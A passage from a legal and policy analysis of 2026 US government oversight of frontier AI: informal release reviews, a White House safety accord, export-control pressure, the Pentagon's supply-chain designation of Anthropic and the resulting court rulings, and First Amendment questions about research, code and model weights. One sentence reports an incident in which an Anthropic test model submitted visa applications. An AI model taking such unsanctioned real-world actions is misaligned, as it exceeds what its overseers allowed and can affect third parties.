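OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

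The public release was delayed only briefly, by about 12 days. But OpenAI agreed to the delay more than a month before the framework was due, so officials were asking a company to limit a release before they had finished the procedure for making such requests. Anthropic's two models had also been offline for two weeks under the export order. OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid the same treatment, although no public evidence shows that officials threatened the company.

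Officials also reportedly began to control who received models early. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had been choosing the organisations that could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the report, both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House said participation was voluntary. If the sources are right, the practice went further than the order, which describes the government and the developer choosing partners together.

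### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page document followed a series of safety failures at AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

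Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four commitments. Each company should:

- build internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that they meet safety requirements and block them from launching cyberattacks;
- put a dedicated team in charge of those controls;
- appoint an external auditor to verify that the controls work;
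- form an independent board committee to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have no deadline for completing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date.

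None of these commitments requires a company to get government permission before a release, so the accord controls releases much less than the GPT-5.6 request did. It may still be enforceable through securities law. Scott Kupor, a leader of the White House's new AI task force, and other officials think that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under that law. For example, a company that ignored its auditor's warning might have to explain itself to shareholders.

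### Emil Michael's warning

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to do its work and advise the president. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The force has already told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

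Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the task force and manages the government's relationship with AI developers. In an October interview, he vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had already named export controls as a possible way to pressure companies, and that Michael agreed they were appropriate. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department.

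Michael gave the example of Anthropic, which he said came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model. Other developers could easily conclude that they too would have very little time to argue with a request.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner argues in an article for the Center for American Progress that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though he concedes that no single step created one. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. Congress has not explicitly authorised any of this. In his view, the companies have "voluntarily" agreed because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

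Conner is most concerned about abuse. Because the rules are secret, officials could let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could approve a model from one company, perhaps one his family had invested in, while delaying a competitor's. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened.

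He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the president.

The government's defenders can point out that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. No law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, so skipping the review is not in itself an offence. The companies also agreed to the requests, and none appears to have challenged one in court.

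Some developers want more government involvement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would bind them all equally, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require collaboration with the government and others.

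Speed is the best practical argument for informal review. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, hospitals and banks need time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model. Congress would probably take months to pass a law, and Kupor argues that a rigid one could quickly become obsolete. A short, agreed delay also gives officials an option between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Rasser criticised the lack of such an option after the June export order.

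These arguments support quick review better than they support secret rules. A company that asks for one public standard for everyone has not agreed to private, case-by-case requests. The order's disclaimer is also weak evidence of consent, because it leaves in place the export powers that make refusal risky.

Conner's evidence is also limited. It comes mainly from one company that the government restricted and from OpenAI, which complied two weeks later. OpenAI may have agreed because it took the security concern seriously, or because it wanted good relations with a large customer.

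Under the current practice, developers may face much of the delay of a licensing system without its protections. A licence normally gives its holder some assurance that the activity is lawful, and an applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Anthropic previewed Fable for the government, but Commerce still restricted the model days after its release.

### When does a request become coercion?

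The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. It thanked the distributors for their cooperation, but also told them that it had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions and that the police had received the lists. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued.

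The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, and Rhode Island argued that distributors were free to ignore its advice. The Court rejected that argument because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It treated the notices as a system of prior restraint and objected that distributors received no hearing and that no judge supervised the commission's decisions.

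In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a regulator with enforcement power. Maria Vullo supervised New York's insurance industry. The National Rifle Association alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in Florida and suggested that her department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court let the lawsuit proceed, assuming for that purpose that the allegations were true.

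The test in *Vullo* is whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably convey a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority or mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the recipient perceived a threat. No single factor is decisive. Officials may still criticise speech and argue forcefully against it.

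Suppose an official tells a developer that government testers have found three serious flaws, explains them and asks for ten days to repair the affected systems. That is probably persuasion. Suppose instead that the official asks for an open-ended delay, gives no reason and mentions how quickly Commerce acted against Anthropic. Because the official has referred to a punishment that the developer knows the government has used before, a court could readily find a threat, even if the official never used that word.

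The public facts about GPT-5.6 fall between these examples. The government could have restricted the model by letter, and OpenAI plainly disliked the request. But no public account gives the officials' exact words or reports a warning of consequences. Michael's interview is much better evidence of a threat, though it came almost four months later. A developer that received a request after October could cite the interview as context.

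The government could argue that it is not coercion to warn a company about the law. Officials may tell a company that an export needs a licence and that they will enforce the requirement. *Vullo* limits that argument, because the Court held that officials may not use even lawful enforcement powers to suppress speech. Michael's warning was also about companies that do not "cooperate", and refusing to cooperate is not itself an export. If officials threatened export controls to make a company accept a voluntary review, the penalty would have only a weak link to any legal violation.

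A developer would still have to prove two things that the book publishers had little trouble proving. The first is that the government was suppressing speech. Lawyers dispute whether releasing a model counts as speech, and officials would say they were preventing cyberattacks, not targeting the model's ideas. The second is that government pressure caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' decisions to remove posts lacked standing to sue, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing them. A developer that had publicly praised the security benefits of a delay would find it harder to prove that pressure caused it.

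### The example company under voluntary review

The example company's model can find and exploit software flaws, so the National Security Agency would probably designate it a covered frontier model. The order does not require the company to submit the model for review, and the accord does not bind the company because it did not sign. The company could therefore release the model's next version without telling anyone.

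If a company refused a review and Commerce responded with an export letter like the one Anthropic received, the company might have to shut its service down within hours. Many companies facing that risk would accept a review, even if they thought the government had no power to impose one.

Before agreeing to a review, the company could negotiate terms. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection, and after the *Monsanto* case the company would want that promise in writing. It could offer access to the running model but not its weights, and it could refuse to explain its training method even if reviewers asked. If officials classified the test results, staff without security clearances might never learn why the government wanted a delay.

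If the officials then asked the company to wait, a written request stating the reason, the length of the delay and the legal basis would help the company, and it could ask for one. A court could apply the test in *Vullo* to that document. If the officials gave only an oral warning about what had happened to Anthropic, a careful record of the conversation would be the company's best evidence of coercion.

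## What can the government impose as a customer?

The government can demand secrecy and other conditions from a company that wants its business. The company can decline, but it can lose more than the sale by doing so. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon bar Anthropic's models from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, because Anthropic had refused a contract term. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that officials broke the law when they also tried to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from defence contractors' private business.

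### How a contract makes work secret

A classified contract creates the tie to the government that ordinary classification requires, and the company agrees to it in writing.

The company first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it can be trusted with classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access. Senior managers must qualify for personal clearances, and investigators check whether foreign owners could influence the company. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

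Each classified contract has a security specification, which sets the clearance level the work requires and points to a classification guide. The guide lists what information about the project is classified, at what level and for how long. It might list the model's name as unclassified but its test results against a particular foreign radar as Top Secret. The contractor's staff apply the guide and have no authority to classify anything else.

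The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created in 1993, sets the everyday rules for storing classified material, using approved computers, reporting suspicious contacts and guarding against disloyal employees. A company that breaks these rules can lose its clearance and any work that depends on it. A contractor also generally needs approval before telling the public even unclassified facts about a classified contract.

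Employees who receive access to classified information must each sign a nondisclosure agreement that continues after they leave the job. The agreement lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure and claim any money the person earns from one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a stricter promise. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing about the agency for review before publication, but he published a book about its work in Vietnam without doing so. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but the Court still awarded the government his profits. Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article, had made no such promise.

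### What a contract leaves free

Under the industrial security rules, officials can classify work that a contractor does outside a classified contract only if the work incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A company's commercial models and the methods it developed before signing the contract therefore stay outside the classification system. Employees may discuss them if they reveal nothing they learned from classified material.

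The secret part of a company's work can be small. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, according to the court's March ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Anthropic supplied a trained model but could not see what officials asked it. The company kept selling its civilian models and publishing research.

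The boundary is harder to maintain if a company trains a model on secret data. The weights may reproduce some of that data, so an agency would have good reason to treat them as classified. The rules are less clear if an engineer discovers a better training method during the project. The agency could classify the method by arguing that the company produced it for the government. The company might reply that the engineer had the idea earlier, and the engineer would still know the method after returning to commercial work. A careful company would record what it knew before the contract began and use separate teams.

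### The two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's limits on how Claude could be used, not about secrecy. After threatening to use the Defense Production Act, officials turned to two laws that let an agency exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk.

Congress passed what is now section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010, because it feared that the global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

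| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information technology more generally |
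| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Under section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also explain the decision to Congress. Section 4713 requires similar findings. It normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, although an agency can postpone this step for urgent national security reasons.

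Under either law, an agency can refuse a supplier's products for the systems the law covers, and can stop other contractors from providing them for those systems. Neither law lets it fine the supplier, take its property or stop it from selling to the public.

### Refusing to buy, and going further

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed a formal determination that relied on both laws.

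Suppose a software company writes a logistics program for the Army and also runs a booking website for dentists. The Army can refuse to buy Claude for its own staff. With a valid supply-chain designation, it can also stop the company from building Claude into the logistics program, if the law covers that program. Hegseth's announcement went further and would have made the company stop using Claude for the dentists' website.

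Anthropic did not dispute the department's right to choose another supplier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with the transition. But the Constitution limits even a refusal to buy. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech, subject to a balancing test.

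The ban on unrelated business had no legal basis, as government lawyers conceded in the California case. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but contractors could not safely assume that. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures, which the company estimated could together cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

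### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in the Northern District of California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". In the memo supporting the designation, Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without public criticism, and Lin found that it had not shown this. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and had granted the company a security clearance during that time.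 On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

Anthropic also won on due process. The government had labelled it a security risk and taken away its right to compete for contracts without first explaining why or hearing its response. A hearing could have corrected a serious mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it cannot reach or alter a model once the military has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it. By the time of the judgment, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely.

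Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the department's records nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. The department's rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did the assessment instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

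Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. She wrote that Anthropic had cited purchasing statutes only in passing and had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Her ruling against the agencies that carried out his order rested on retaliation and due process, so it does not establish that a president can never direct what agencies buy.

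Five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, defeated a separate claim that they had imposed an unauthorised sanction, because the records did not show they had made final decisions. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no part and won on every claim.

Lin concluded that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. She left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

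### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 Act gives a supplier 60 days after notice to bring its case in the D.C. Circuit. The court declined to suspend the designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

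On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's central statement about the statute, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Katsas began by giving the words "manipulate" and "deny" broad meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Manipulating a product can mean controlling it skilfully, and denying a function can mean declining to allow it. The court noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals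 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Under these broad definitions, Anthropic could pose a supply-chain risk even if it acted with good intentions.

Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but that did not change the result. Katsas reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Lin had considered the same concern but gave more weight to the department's control over testing and installation. Testing can catch many unwanted changes, but a department that wants the newest model still depends on how the developer chose to train it.

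The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's possible use of Claude. Avoiding that review is the department's most practical reason for doing more than ending its own contracts, since other suppliers may have built Claude into their products. Lin had pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or barred, and that the department never explained why those rules were inadequate.

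The majority held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because the department had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his decision. Katsas also thought the need for speed justified letting Anthropic respond after the exclusion. He rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

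Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. An honest supplier that openly enforces a contract does not fit that description. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

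The wording supports Katsas's reading. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 but "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But his reading covers a wide range of ordinary business, because nearly every software supplier controls what its product does and declines to allow some uses. Suppliers' main remaining protection is the agency's own finding that exclusion is necessary. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

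The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop using a product, but a weaker one for putting a supplier that openly states its restrictions in the same legal category as a saboteur.

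### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed designations under different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. An open contract dispute can therefore count as "manipulate" under the other law without counting as "subvert" under section 3252.

The two courts also reviewed different records. Lin considered the president's and Hegseth's public statements as challenged actions in their own right, along with sworn evidence from Anthropic's staff that the government had not rebutted. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one formal exclusion, and its record included the exchange that ended with Hegseth's refusal in June. It also deferred more to the department's security judgment. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security but found no specific basis for suspecting sabotage.

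Some conflict remains despite these differences. Both designations came from the same determination on 3 March, yet Lin attributed the government's actions largely to Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas attributed the exclusion to its refusal of a contract term. The government's own argument in California makes Katsas's explanation harder to accept, because its lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. Neither court has to follow the other, so only the Supreme Court could bind both to a single answer.

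For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business, including its right to compete for work at civilian agencies.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier precedent. By 20 November, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three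 major cases.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The example company as a supplier

Until the example company signs a contract, officials cannot classify its training method or weights, and the industrial security rules do not bind it. It can turn down a contract that requires secrecy or unrestricted use of its model. Section 4713 could still apply to it, because military contractors may already use the model over the internet. On Katsas's reading, the Pentagon could treat the company's enforcement of its ban on attacking computer systems as a supply-chain risk and bar contractors from using the model in their work on Pentagon systems. The company would lose those sales, but it could keep its other customers and publish its method or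 weights.

If the company then agrees to adapt the model for an intelligence agency, using classified records of foreign networks, it would need a facility clearance. Researchers who are not US citizens could not ordinarily join the project, because the government grants full clearances only to citizens. The adapted weights would probably be classified, but the original weights and training method would not be, so the researchers could still publish the method if they left out everything they had learned from the classified work.

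If the agency later demanded broader rights to use the model, the company could insist on the terms of the existing contract. But the agency could choose not to renew it, and might also try to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A contractual promise to settle disputes over use before any exclusion would help the company, though it might not prevent an urgent designation.

The company would give up much more if it let the agency pay for improvements to its training method. Officials could classify those improvements because the company would be producing them for the government. The payment might also give the government a property interest in a resulting invention, which would make a secrecy order easier to obtain if the company applied for a patent. The company would keep more freedom to publish if it sold the finished model and paid for its own research.

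## Does the First Amendment protect AI research, weights and outputs?

The First Amendment almost certainly protects a paper that describes a training method, and it probably protects source code that engineers share to explain one. It gives a model's weights less protection, and perhaps none. The government would therefore find it harder to force a company to keep its research secret than to stop it from releasing its weights. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech.

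### Why courts distrust bans on publication

Courts distrust prior restraints, which block speech in advance, more than they distrust punishment afterwards. This is because they keep the public from hearing the speech, and the judge has to rely on a prediction of harm.

The leading case began with the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it to close the *Press*. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law five to four. The officials could sue for libel over what the paper had printed, but the state could not stop future issues. The Court mentioned a few exceptions, including the one for wartime troop movements that Judge Warren later relied on.

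In the Pentagon Papers case, the government kept the *New York Times* from publishing for about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. All nine justices wrote separately, and lawyers most often quote Justice Potter Stewart, who said he could not be sure that disclosure would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat his words as the test and conclude that the government cannot satisfy it just by invoking national security. Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive* is a rare example of a court finding the danger great enough.

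A licensing system is also a prior restraint if people need an official's permission to speak. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without doing so, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set out the safeguards that such a system needs:

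- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief.
- The court must decide promptly.

Licensing officials also need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse permission because they dislike the speaker. The Court later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system that applies regardless of content, such as one for large events in a park, does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards.

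Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could meet these requirements. The government's 2026 review would have trouble meeting them if it became compulsory and a court treated releasing a model as speech. Its threshold is classified, its procedure is unpublished, and no official has to justify a delay to a judge.

### How good the government's reasons must be

When a law restricts speech without forbidding it in advance, judges choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how strong a justification the government needs:

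- Strict scrutiny applies if the law singles out speech for its subject or message. The government needs a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies if the law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what anybody says. The government needs an important interest, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Many laws pass.
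- Rational-basis review applies if the law does not restrict speech at all. The government needs only a legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it. Nearly all laws pass.

A law against explaining how to train a model would face strict scrutiny, because officials would have to read an explanation to know whether the law covered it. By contrast, a limit on the volume of loudspeaker vans would face intermediate scrutiny.

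### Code that both explains and acts

Software is hard to classify under the First Amendment because the same program can explain an idea to a reader and make a computer carry it out. Trained people can read source code, but hardly anybody reads the object code that a computer runs. Courts began to address the problem in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

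The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption source code but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that officials restricted the disk because foreigners could easily use it to encrypt messages, not because of the ideas on it. He therefore held that the rule was content-neutral, and that it passed intermediate scrutiny. An appeals court later returned the case to him without reviewing that reasoning.

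The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, or the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). He sued and won in the trial court, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers used source code to express ideas precisely and let colleagues check them, and that the code was protected even though a computer could also run it. It struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for building something.

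The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The dispute ended before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, although lawyers still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function mattered only at the next stage, when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the export rules.

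In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, as both source and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that both forms could be speech when one programmer sent them to another. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not the information it conveyed.

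The most recent appellate ruling makes it harder to claim any First Amendment protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it is a good way to teach somebody how to rob one.

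Under Krause's test, a court looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. She did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had not explained what each type of file did.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) ask the Supreme Court, on behalf of Defense Distributed, to reverse that ruling. They argue that a court should, as in *Junger*, first accept that code communicates and then consider whether its function justifies a restriction. They report that a federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), and the Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

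Under *Junger*, the government has to justify any restriction on source code, but the Third Circuit's test first requires an AI company to show that its code expresses something. If the company cannot show this, the government needs little justification for the restriction.

### A paper describing a training method

The case for protecting a research paper is simple. Researchers write papers for other people to read, and a paper has no effect until a reader understands it and decides to act. The First Amendment protects scientific writing as well as political argument. An order not to publish a paper is therefore a prior restraint on speech, and the government must meet the standard set in the Pentagon Papers case.

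Mark and Scher accept this reasoning, but suggest that research done inside a company might receive less protection than academic work. That seems doubtful for a technical paper. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, but that category is mainly advertising, and a paper on training methods offers nothing for sale.

The best objection is that some papers give instructions that readers could follow. Warren thought that Morland's article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and the government could say the same of a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. But before the method hurt anyone, a reader would have to obtain data, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power, train a model without effective safeguards, and then misuse it. The damage would therefore be hard to call direct or immediate. The government would have a better case against a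 paper listing unrepaired flaws in hospital software, because an attacker could use the list the same day.

Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of danger, and that nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction comparable to a nuclear bomb's. A model that can break into widely used software would provide some of that evidence, but only about the finished model. The government would still have to connect that danger to the research paper it wanted to restrain.

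Prosecuting authors after publication would not be a prior restraint, but a law that singled out papers on training methods would normally face strict scrutiny. Few companies would need to test this under present export rules, because those rules exempt published information. A Harvard Law Review essay describes that exemption as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

### Source code for training a model

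An engineer can explain a training method exactly by publishing the code that carries it out. Other engineers can read the code, find mistakes and suggest improvements without running it. Under the reasoning of *Bernstein* and *Junger*, such code is a way of communicating ideas, much like an equation.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, since people write, discuss and refine them in readable text. They caution that *Bernstein* concerned academic work and that a company's private code raises different questions. Krause's test would probably also favour protecting code that a company published with a paper and explanatory comments, but it might not favour protecting a program that the company sent to a customer only to be run.

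The government answers that the same file also makes a machine do something. In *Karn* and *Corley*, the courts were willing to treat the code as speech, but the government won both cases because it was regulating what the code did.

A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on source code, and strict scrutiny if officials were really trying to suppress the method. The facts are better for an AI developer than they were for Corley, whose program could unlock a film on an ordinary home computer, because training code cannot produce a frontier model without data and thousands of expensive chips. The government would have to explain why it needed to restrict the code when it could restrict the chips.

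### Weights

No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The argument that they are has four steps:

1. A file of weights contains information, because it records what a model learned from its training data.
2. The Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech.
3. Researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, test the developer's claims and build on the work.
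4. *Corley* accepted that even object code can be speech when programmers exchange it, so a file can qualify even if it is very hard to read.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Krause points out that the sentence in *Sorrell* was not part of the Court's ruling, and she compares functional code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information.

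Rozenshtein disputes the third. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by looking at them. They are mainly used to tell a computer how to turn an input into an output. He accepts that computational analysis can reveal something about a model, and that weights resemble scientific data, but he does not think either point changes their primary use. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. According to Krause's more exact account of *Bernstein*, the judges expressed no opinion on object code because nobody had shown them how people might use it expressively.

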